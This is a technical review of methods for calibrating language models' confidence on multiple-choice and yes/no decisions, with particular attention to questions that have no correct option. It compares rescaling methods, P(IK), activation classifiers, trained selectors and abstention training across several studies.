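Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of the confidences 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and gets 5, 8 and 7 of them right. Isotonic regression changes 0.6 to 0.5, the accuracy at that level. Accuracy then drops from 0.8 at confidence 0.7 to 0.7 at confidence 0.8. The method doesn't allow a higher confidence to be mapped to a lower probability, so it pools those 20 answers and assigns both levels 15/20 = 0.75.

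### Limits that follow from the formulas

Temperature scaling keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1, so no temperature can bring the highest probability below 1/K, where K is the number of options. The table shows the earlier nitrogen question at several temperatures, with and without its correct option, lightning.

| T | Confidence with lightning listed | Confidence with lightning deleted |
|---|---|---|
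| 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.33 |

With "lightning" removed from the options, no answer is correct, so the calibrated confidence is 0. Temperature scaling can't lower the confidence below 0.33, because three options remain. At T = 5, the model's confidence is higher on this question than on the version with a correct answer, which has one more option.

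The usual way to fit the rescaling is to raise the probability of the correct options, so it can't include questions with no correct option. Adding "none of the above" to the list would give them one.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression require only a label for whether the chosen answer was right, so they can be fitted on none-correct questions, and they can return values below 1/K. But if either method were fitted on none-correct questions alone, it would map every confidence to about 0. The ECE on those questions would be close to 0, and the same function would also give a confidence of about 0 to every right answer on other questions.

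Rescaling can also do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Any strictly increasing function of confidence, such as Platt scaling when a is positive, keeps answers in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties, as in the example above, and these may change AUROC slightly.

Temperature scaling can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence, but only when there are three or more options. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A temperature of 0.5 changes their confidences to 0.51 and 0.63, reversing the order. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*) rescaled Gemma-4-31B's yes/no scores on whether one variable directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the model's ECE and Brier score, but AUROC hardly changed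 and every wrong answer stayed wrong.

### Where correction works

Correction works best when a model's probabilities are wrong by a similar amount on many similar questions. Rafe and Das tested eight decision models on four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether a Wikipedia discussion will turn into a personal attack. They corrected the probabilities for each answer with a temperature fitted on other answers from the same task. Jev's pooled ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.038, and the other seven models ended between 0.026 and 0.038. Pooling hides some of the remaining error, because overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another. On single tasks, the corrected ECEs ranged from 0.031 to 0.105, which is still a large improvement.

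Scaling can help general language models as much. On a set of workflow decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, it lowered the ECE of Gemma-4-31B's option probabilities from 0.244 to 0.064. Jev's ECE on those decisions was already 0.033, which left little room for improvement.

An underconfident model can need correction just as badly. Sharma and colleagues asked Jev whether emails were phishing and assumed that missing an attack is as bad as raising 20 false alarms. Under that assumption, a program should flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's yes/no answers were about 98% accurate, but it gave nearly all legitimate emails a probability above 4.8%, so this rule flagged 498 of 500 emails. Sharma and colleagues fitted a temperature of 0.21 to this question. With that correction, the rule would flag only emails to which Jev had originally given a phishing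 probability above about 35%.

The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) gives results for eight open models on 213 questions. A fitted temperature lowered the ECE of seven, including Qwen3-8B (from about 0.27 to 0.11), but raised that of Granite-3.3-8B from at most 0.28 to 0.30. According to the report, a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

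### Separate corrections for different questions

Khan and Misri grouped 1,065 answers from the English version of Laya by question type and number of options. The model was underconfident on 681 questions with three to five options, where its mean confidence was 63% and its accuracy 69%. It was overconfident on 270 questions with twelve options, where its mean confidence was 95% and its accuracy 72%. These errors partly canceled out in the pooled expected calibration error (ECE), which was 0.073, while the average ECE of the groups was 0.143.

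| Correction | Pooled ECE | Average ECE of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.173 | 0.210 |
| One temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.073 |

The single temperature of 2.43 lowered confidence on every question, including those where confidence was already too low. Temperatures fitted separately were 0.75 for questions with three to five options and 4.20 for questions with twelve.

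Laya's overconfidence on long lists comes partly from an earlier correction. The released model has a stored temperature of 0.1006 for questions with eleven or more options, which multiplies the differences between scores by about ten. Laya's software replaces any value below 0.5 with 0.5, but that still sharpens probabilities that needed softening. On the 270 twelve-option questions in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), the ECE was 0.225 as released, would have been 0.271 with the stored value, and fell to 0.164 with no temperature. The best temperature lowered it to 0.046, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because the temperature was chosen using the same questions. Khan and Misri, who fitted the temperature on one set of questions and tested it on another, got 0.059.

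Rescaling needs few labelled answers. With ten per group, temperature scaling lowered the groups' average ECE to 0.089. Platt scaling needed about 20 per group to do about as well, and isotonic regression needed about 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling did best, with an average ECE of 0.046 compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. The more flexible methods are risky on very small groups. In a group of 25 yes/no questions, isotonic regression returned a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 for every answer. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a correction is necessary. That group had an ECE of 0.154, but a perfectly calibrated model could reach 0.195 by chance with so few questions.

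Correcting each group's confidences separately can let a user accept many more answers. Khan and Misri looked for a confidence threshold at which 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On the original confidences, a single threshold accepted only 6.9% of the answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. After the separate corrections, a single threshold accepted 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each group on the original confidences did almost as well, accepting 45.4%, with 10.3% wrong. Most of the gain therefore comes from treating the groups separately, whether by rescaling or by setting separate thresholds.

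Even these groups mix texts that need different corrections. Among questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 percentage points on Japanese texts and overconfident by 15 on Arabic ones, so no single temperature can fix both. Language models generated all the texts and labels, so the fitted temperatures would probably not suit a company's real messages.

### Corrections that do not carry over

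A user can measure a correction's benefit only on labelled questions, but applies the correction to new ones. In their main test, Khan and Misri fitted the correction on some questions from seven datasets and tested it on other questions from the same datasets. When they instead left out one whole dataset and tested on it, the groups' average ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, rather than to 0.073 as in the main test. They repeated the comparison on 33 versions of Laya. Correction helped 31 versions when the test questions came from the same datasets and 21 when they came from a left-out dataset.

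The Turkish decision model ufakzeka-karar provides a clearer failure. Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-karar*, trained a first version without four questions about customer-support messages, then fitted a temperature for each question type on validation data. These temperatures lowered the model's calibration error from 0.051 to 0.034 on a development set of 255 support questions. On 2,311 examples of the four new questions, they raised it from 0.027 to 0.045. (Teke uses a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins.)

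Teke's likely explanation is that the model was slightly overconfident on the validation data, so the correction lowered its confidence too much for questions where it had been better calibrated. The error also rose for the released version, from 0.036 to 0.064, but that version had been trained on the four questions, so only the first result tests a correction on unseen questions. Teke gives no margins of error for these changes.

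*Narrow Decision Models* reports a similar result for a temperature fitted on artificial questions. This temperature cut the ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on artificial choice questions. On yes/no questions, where the model was already well calibrated, a fitted temperature raised the ECE from 0.012 to 0.030. The temperature fitted on artificial questions also made the probabilities worse on public data. For a set of requests to voice assistants, the average −log p of the right answer rose from 0.123 to 0.232.

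A change in the number of options can be enough to make rescaling worsen calibration. Rafe and Das found that Kev-9B's built-in temperature of 2.30 roughly halved its ECE on the social-science tasks, from 0.295 to 0.138, but raised it from 0.051 to 0.377 on questions with 150 options.

With a softmax, the same temperature can lower the best option's probability much more when there are many options, because each of the others gains a little. Suppose the best option's score is 8 points above all the others, which are tied. With four options, a temperature of 2.30 lowers its probability from 0.999 to 0.92. With 150 options, the same temperature lowers it from 0.95 to 0.18.

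Changes in the text matter less, at least in one test. When Khan and Misri put their texts in capital letters, the groups' average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal texts lowered it to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized texts lowered it to 0.116.

Rescaling was also an incomplete fix in an earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested four chat models on questions about US court cases. All four were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.057 for PaLM 2 to 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but was less well calibrated (0.190) than GPT-3.5 (0.099). The researchers tried a scaling correction and concluded that "challenges remain". The questions were open-ended and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about option probabilities in current models.

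### Low error from flat probabilities

A correction can produce a low ECE by giving nearly every answer the same uninformative confidence. In Rafe and Das's test, the multilingual version of Laya got 35% of the workflow decisions right, while always choosing the most common answer would have got 47%. Scaling still lowered its ECE from 0.279 to 0.044. Rafe and Das explain that both versions of Laya reached low ECEs only by moving towards equal probabilities for all options. The rescaled probabilities correctly indicate that the model is of no use on these questions, but the low ECE alone would suggest that the correction had succeeded.

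The same caution applies to part of the improvement on the social-science tasks. When predicting which discussions would turn into personal attacks, no decision model was more than 57% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A well-calibrated model with accuracy this low has to report a confidence only a little over 0.5 most of the time. Before correction, no decision model could answer more than 1% of the pooled social-science questions with an error rate of 5% or less, whatever confidence threshold was used. On the two-option tasks, a temperature can't improve this because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

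Chat training may make this outcome more common. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that many chat-trained models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether the answer is right or wrong. Temperature scaling can lower this nearly constant confidence to the model's average accuracy, which makes the ECE misleadingly low.

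### Correcting confidence when no option is right

Whether a fitted correction raises or lowers confidence depends on the questions used to fit it. Sharma and colleagues fitted temperatures on generated support tickets and emails, each with a right answer among its options. The table shows some of the results. A dash means that every answer used for the fit was right, so no sensible temperature exists.

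| Model | Ticket priority | Phishing, yes or no | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.66 | 0.21 | – |
| Kev-9B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Laya, English version | 5.04 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.97 | 2.15 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.13 | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.15 | – | 0.17 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that users should correct each model separately for each question, because even the direction of a model's error can differ between questions.

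Jev was underconfident on ticket priority, so its temperature of 0.66 raises confidence. With two options, a confidence of 0.89 corresponds to odds of 0.89/0.11 = 8.09. Dividing the scores by 0.66 raises the odds to the power 1/0.66, which gives odds of 23.7 and a confidence of 23.7/24.7 = 0.96. If neither option is right, rescaling therefore increases the error from 0.89 to 0.96.

Jev's mean confidence was 0.89 both on tickets whose true queue was missing from the list and on tickets with a missing account type. The temperature is for the priority question, so it applies better to tickets with a missing account type, where two priority levels were possible. If each level is right half the time, rescaling increases Jev's overconfidence on these tickets from 39 to about 46 percentage points. The same calculation is only an illustration for the missing queue, because Sharma and colleagues report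 confidence on those tickets without a refitted temperature.

Rescaling happens to help when a model is overconfident. With two options, Gemma's temperature of 5.13 would lower a confidence of 0.89 to 0.60. But the confidence would stay above 0.5 even if both options were plainly wrong, and the same temperature would also lower the model's confidence in right answers.

The worst case is a question that the model always answers correctly during the fit. Minimizing the average −log p then pushes the temperature toward 0 and every confidence toward 1. For example, a support desk whose model picks the right queue for every labelled ticket could fit such a temperature, and then send tickets that have no suitable queue to a wrong one with confidence near 1.

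*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) replaces any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, because temperatures fitted on its calibration data did not always suit the benchmark. This rule also prevents rescaling from raising confidence on questions with no correct option. However, it leaves underconfident models underconfident, as in the phishing example.

### When the share of unanswerable questions changes

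A user can add none-correct questions to the labelled data and fit a function to whether each answer was right. That works only as long as such questions stay equally common. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answerable questions at one confidence level, and none-correct questions get the same confidence. If a share u of the questions at that level has no correct option, the true accuracy is

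$$0.9 \times (1 - u)$$

The table shows how far two corrected confidences would be from this accuracy.

| None-correct share | True accuracy | Error if fitted on answerable questions (reports 0.90) | Error if fitted with 10% none-correct (reports 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 10% | 0.81 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.54 | +0.36 | +0.27 |

If the user knows that the share of tickets that fit no queue has risen from 10% to 40%, they can calculate the new average: 0.81 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.54. But a company that has just launched a product may not know the new share. Even the right average would be too low for the answerable questions and too high for the rest.

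Rescaling is more promising if the model is already much less confident on none-correct questions, as Kev-9B was on the support tickets. A function fitted to labelled tickets of both kinds could map its confidences around 0.4 to almost 0 and leave those around 0.9 nearly unchanged. A larger share of none-correct tickets would then worsen calibration only slightly, since few of them would have a high confidence. Jev's confidence fell much less, so a correction based on it would distinguish the two kinds of ticket less well.

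These are calculations, which an experiment could test directly by fitting one correction on answerable questions and then reporting the error separately for questions with no correct option, invented subjects, missing evidence and events after the cutoff. None of these studies ran that experiment.

### Anchoring forecasts to a known rate

One simple correction has worked for events after the cutoff. Every Friday, Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, gave Jev the week's most widely published headlines and asked whether the Nasdaq-100, an index of large US technology and other companies, would close lower four weeks later.

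TypeSafe doesn't publish Jev's training cutoff, so the cutoff was estimated by comparing the probabilities of "true" that the model assigned to true and false statements about market events. The difference was about 0.9 for events in 2022 and March 2023, 0.21 to 0.45 for August to November 2024, and close to zero for January and April 2025. The test therefore uses forecasts from January 2025 onward, 87 of them with headlines.

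Jev gave a decline an average probability of 0.48, but the index fell in only about 38% of the periods. The forecasts barely varied, staying between 0.45 and 0.54 even in the week of the US tariff announcement in April 2025. Zając and Dyrek shifted them so that their average matched the long-run rate of declines:

$$\text{logit}(\text{new } p) = \text{logit}(p) - \text{average logit of Jev's forecasts so far} + \text{logit}(\text{historical rate})$$

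The historical rate, from data since 1990, was about 36.5%. Rescaling changes a forecast of 0.54 to roughly 0.42, and one of 0.45 to 0.34. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.101 to 0.015 without using any outcomes from the test period.

Temperature scaling would suit this problem badly because, with two options, it never changes a probability of 0.5. Lowering 0.48 to 0.365 would require a temperature of about 0.14, which would also raise 0.54 to 0.75. Platt scaling can shift probabilities, but it has to learn the shift from outcomes. Zając and Dyrek tried both Platt scaling and isotonic regression with between 26 and 87 past outcomes, and both made the forecasts worse than giving the historical rate every week. Each outcome covers four weeks and overlaps with others, so the whole test contains only about 22 independent outcomes.

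The shift worked partly because the market behaved much as it had in the past. In a long downturn, the same correction would have made the forecasts too low. It also added no information about which weeks would be followed by a decline. After the shift, Jev's Brier score was 0.236, compared with 0.235 for forecasting the historical rate every week. AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.511, but both values are about what guessing would give. The rise was possible only because the researchers recalculated the shift each week.

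Jev's error was larger for a rarer event, a fall of more than 10%. It gave such a fall an average probability of 0.24, although one had followed only about 4% of past weeks. The shift lowered the average to 0.047 and the ECE from 0.22 to 0.024. Only two weeks in the test were followed by such a fall, both in the same sell-off, so the test can't show whether Jev can tell dangerous weeks from safe ones.

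Even an uninformative forecast can reduce an investor's returns if its average is wrong. Zając and Dyrek simulated an investor who divides money between the index and short-term government debt according to the forecasts. With Jev's original probabilities, the investor held about 1% in the index and earned 3.1% a year. With the shifted probabilities, the investor held 98% and earned 14.5%, slightly less than the 15.3% from holding the index throughout. The gain comes almost entirely from owning shares in a rising market, and 22 independent periods are too few to show that it would recur.

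This correction requires a reliable historical rate, which many questions don't have. A support desk that knows what share of its tickets have no suitable queue could use the same idea, by shifting the average probability of "none of the above" to match that share. This works only if its list includes that option, because otherwise there is no probability to shift.

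## Signals that add information beyond the option probabilities

Rescaling the option probabilities does little for unanswerable questions if the model is about as confident on them as on questions it can answer. A remedy has to supply new evidence about whether a question is answerable, and the evidence needed depends on what is missing. If the right option is missing, the remedy has to check each remaining option against the facts. If the model lacks the fact, the remedy has to detect a gap in the training data or the prompt. The right option can be missing even when the model has the fact, as when a model has learned that lightning returns nitrogen to the ground but the list of options omits lightning.

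### Judging each option separately

Asking a model "is this answer right?" about each option allows all the probabilities to be low. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for each of four possible years for the signing of a treaty. Only one year can be right, so these probabilities add up to a 0.4 chance that the list contains it, which leaves a 0.6 chance that it doesn't. On 100 such questions, the probabilities are calibrated if about 40 of the lists contain the right year.

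If all 100 lists lacked the right year, the separate probabilities would be too high by 0.1, while the highest probability in a choice question would be too high by at least 0.25. Rescaling the separate probabilities to sum to 1 would remove this advantage.

Judging each option separately only works if the probabilities add up to about 100% when one option is right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, checked this with six open chat models on MMLU, where exactly one of the four options is right. They showed each model one option at a time and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. When the option appeared in the user's message, the four confidences added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how they asked. When the same option appeared as the model's own reply, the totals were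 198% to 315%.

The table shows how much the average confidence in an option rose when it appeared as the model's own answer.

| How the model gave its confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Written percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The rise was especially harmful for some wrong options, which got a confidence near 0 when presented as the user's answer and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. When a question has no correct option, it is therefore better to present the options as the user's suggestions. This requires nothing extra, but it isn't enough, because even a total of 135% is too far from 100% to show how likely it is that no option is right. Jev and Qwen3.8-27B came closer in the earlier test, at 114% and 71%.

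A correction fitted on labelled yes/no answers could reduce such errors and lower every option's probability below 1/K. But the errors in yes/no probabilities are uneven. Munot found an ECE of 3 to 9 percentage points for Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Between 46% and 78% of the answers had a probability of "yes" below 0.1, nearly all for plainly wrong options. Without these easy cases, the ECE was 8 to 18 points. On the human-rights cases, the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency reached 40 points in one part of the probability range.

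The wording of the yes/no question also matters. For the question about whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, Munot first asked whether each passage "supports" the answer. Luna's probability of "yes" was at most 0.01 for the eight passages about tennis tournaments. When Munot asked whether each passage was "needed" to answer the question, the probability rose to 0.80 for one of them, although none of them was needed. This is a single example, but it shows a serious problem, because the method relies on the absolute level of the probabilities and a small change in wording can shift it.

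Neither study reports how low the yes/no probabilities fall when no option is right. Munot's yes/no questions included the 153 human-rights cases without a listed violation, but the published ECEs combine them with the other cases. The closest evidence is the earlier test in which GPT-4o rejected 70% to 80% of wrong options presented as claims. If its judgments were independent, GPT-4o would reject every option on a question with three options, all wrong, only 34% to 51% of the time.

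### Asking whether the model knows the answer

Another approach estimates the chance of a right answer before the model gives one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to a language model and trained it to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. For each training question, they had the model write 30 answers. If 20 were right, the target for P(IK) was 20/30.

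The largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions when it had been trained on trivia. The table gives P(IK)'s AUROC for separating questions the model could usually answer from those it couldn't.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
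| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Models trained to predict P(IK) on trivia alone were often poorly calibrated on the other tasks, usually giving values that were too low. P(IK) also seems to reflect a question's general difficulty more than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on questions that only the second model got right.

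P(IK) responded to evidence in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. They had trained it only on questions without articles. This is encouraging for questions with missing evidence, but the test questions all had answers, so the study doesn't show what P(IK) would be for an invented subject. P(IK) also can't show that the right option is missing, because it is computed from the question without any options.

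Asking a model whether it knows the answer is easier than training an extra output, but the results are weak. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this on 1,000 short factual questions with 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon compared the questions on which a model chose to abstain with the same number of questions that had the lowest P(IK). Abstaining on the low-P(IK) questions would have withheld about six more right answers per 100 abstentions than the models' own choices did, although the difference could be due to chance.

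Asking whether an answer was true after it was given did better, withholding about seven fewer correct answers than the models' own choices did. Both comparisons changed considerably when Moon accounted for answers that differed between prompts. These questions were also all answerable.

### Detecting missing evidence from internal activations

A small classifier can also use a model's internal activations to estimate whether the evidence needed to answer a question is missing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions with passages that might not answer them. In one unanswerable example, the question is about the Western Bloc but the passage is about the Eastern Bloc. The classifier used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and Platt scaling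 turned its score into a probability that the passage contains the answer.

On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, the AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.934 for Gemma. The Brier scores were 0.088 and 0.099, respectively. Half of the questions were answerable, and always giving a probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. On questions about made-up documents, the AUROCs were above 0.99, but the researchers found that simple features of the text help predict whether those questions are answerable.

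Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on unanswerable examples with the passages deleted, so it never saw a related passage that lacked the answer during training. The AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 fell to 0.923 for Qwen and 0.904 for Gemma, even though they calibrated both versions on the same realistic examples.

The probability that the model gives to a prescribed refusal is another signal, and it takes less compute. After calibration, its Brier score for Qwen was 0.097, only slightly worse than the classifier's. The researchers also used the classifier to replace Qwen's doubtful answers with refusals, but they couldn't establish that this was better than leaving the answers unchanged.

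A classifier trained on one kind of unanswerable question may also fail on another. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on six open models. The questions included mathematics problems with a quantity missing, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

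| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One mathematics set | The other mathematics set | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| One set with passages | The other set with passages | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| SelfAware, questions nobody can answer | A mathematics set | 0.46 to 0.57 |

On SelfAware, the classifiers separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but a classifier using only the question's words reached 0.94, so much of that success may come from the style of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes SelfAware's unanswerable questions from those whose answer exists but is unavailable to the model, such as an event after its training cutoff or a value withheld from a document. Good results on SelfAware are weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect questions whose answers are unavailable.

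Kamiński and colleagues also had their classifier replace a model's answer with a refusal when it judged a question unanswerable. This worked better than leaving the model's answers unchanged but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain. Anyone building such a classifier should therefore compare it with a simple prompt first.

### Training for calibrated confidence or abstention

Researchers can also train a model to judge whether an answer is right. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to give better confidence estimates than asking an untrained model for its confidence. For open-ended questions, a small classifier on top of the unchanged model wasn't enough, and the researchers had to adjust the model itself.

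Training a model to predict which of its answers are right can improve AUROC, which rescaling leaves essentially unchanged. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, then trained a copy of the model to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. On new trivia questions, the trained copy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the original model's own judgment. Fitting a rescaling function to the same 8,000 labels left the original model's AUROC at 0.779.

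The selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors. The table shows averages for confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. All the trivia labels come from TriviaQA. NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions that the researchers did not use for training or calibration.

| Questions | Method | Answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original judgment, rescaled | 20.2% | 23.0% |
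| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| NQ-Open | Original judgment, rescaled | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The selector also helped on NQ-Open, but 43% of its answers were wrong, even though it was supposed to release only those with at least a 65% chance of being right. Refusing every question would have scored better under the study's scoring rule. In Moon's tests of untrained models, a correction fitted on TriviaQA and applied to another question set, PopQA, also scored worse than abstaining every time at a threshold of 0.75.

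Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or say "IDK". The results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the training worked best. One possible difficulty with the reward is that the training compares several replies to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher penalty for errors lowers every reply's target score equally, and the model learns nothing from it about when to abstain.

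Abstention learned in training can also fail when the threshold or the prompt wording changes. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt, either 0.5 or 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which the training hadn't included, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

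Neither Moon nor Terven and colleagues tested questions that have no answer. A selector could learn from such questions if every answer to them counted as wrong in training, but it might then reject too many good answers. The Llama model that Tam and colleagues trained to choose "none of the above" had that problem.

### A separately calibrated "none of these" output

Adding "none of the above" to the list helps only if the model assigns it a sensible probability. In the video-question tests by Wang and colleagues, the option's probability was usually close to 0 even when it was the right answer, and moving it to another position in the list didn't fix this.

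*Narrow Decision Models* proposes training a small decision model for one organization and treating "none of these" as an output that needs its own calibration. The main example is a public legal office that sends court communications to the right unit. The design provides two signals that no unit is suitable:

- "None of these" is an option in the softmax, with training examples in which it is right.
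- Each of the other options gets an adequacy score, which the model computes before comparing the options with one another. All the adequacy scores can therefore be low at once, as with separate yes/no questions.

After fitting a temperature, the designers shift the probability of "none of these" much as Zając and Dyrek shifted Jev's market forecasts. They take the logit of that probability, subtract the logit of how often "none of these" was correct in the calibration data, and add the logit of how often it is correct in actual use.

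Suppose 20% of the calibration documents had no suitable unit, but only 5% of the documents the office receives have none. Adjusting for this difference lowers a probability of 0.5 for "none of these" to 0.17. The office has to know the 5% figure to make this adjustment, which also assumes that documents with no suitable unit are otherwise similar in both settings.

In the test on 627 artificial questions described earlier, adequacy flagged far more of the questions with no suitable option than the "none of these" option did, but it also wrongly flagged far more of the questions that had one. The two signals separate the two kinds of question about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the "none of these" option and 0.76 for adequacy, so much of the difference comes from where the threshold falls.

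False alarms matter more when unsuitable cases are rare. If 50 of 1,000 documents have no suitable unit and the rates from that test still hold, the "none of these" option would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag 24 others. Adequacy would catch 33 and wrongly flag about 275. An office that can check about 300 documents might prefer adequacy, but neither is good enough for routing documents without checks.

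The designers also ran a small test on real documents. They trained a version to recognize 28 types of legal document, then gave it 60,000 documents that an existing AI classifier could not place. The new model had seen no such documents in training, and its adequacy score marked 58% of them as outside the 28 types. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the false alarm rate on documents that do belong to one of the types. The paper also gives no separate calibration error for "none of these", so it is unclear whether that probability is calibrated.

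### What each method requires

The methods differ greatly in cost and in who can use them.

| Method | Labels | Computation | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question per option | None to start; graded answers to correct the probabilities | One question per option | Yes/no probabilities or stated confidence |
| P(IK) from a prompt | None to start; graded answers to correct it | One extra question | Probabilities of the reply |
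| Trained P(IK) | 30 graded answers per training question | Retraining the whole model | Weights |
| Classifier on activations | A few hundred answerable and unanswerable questions | Very little beyond reading the prompt | Internal activations |
| Trained selector | About 1,000 to 8,000 graded answers | Under an hour per training run for Terven and colleagues, then one check per answer | Answers of the original model; weights of the selector |
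| Separate "none of these" output | Questions with and without a suitable option | Training a small model, then one pass per request | Full control of the decision model |

Users of a hosted model such as Jev can't read its activations or retrain it, but they can ask it yes/no questions or train another model to check its answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models could learn to judge other models' answers without access to their internals. Training Terven and colleagues' selector was also much faster than retraining the answering model. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for 12 runs of reinforcement learning.

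Labels for unanswerable questions are the harder requirement. It is easy to create questions with no correct option by deleting the right one, but for questions with missing evidence, someone has to confirm that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Deleting the whole passage avoids that work, but in Zhang and colleagues' test, the resulting classifier was worse than one trained on realistic passages.
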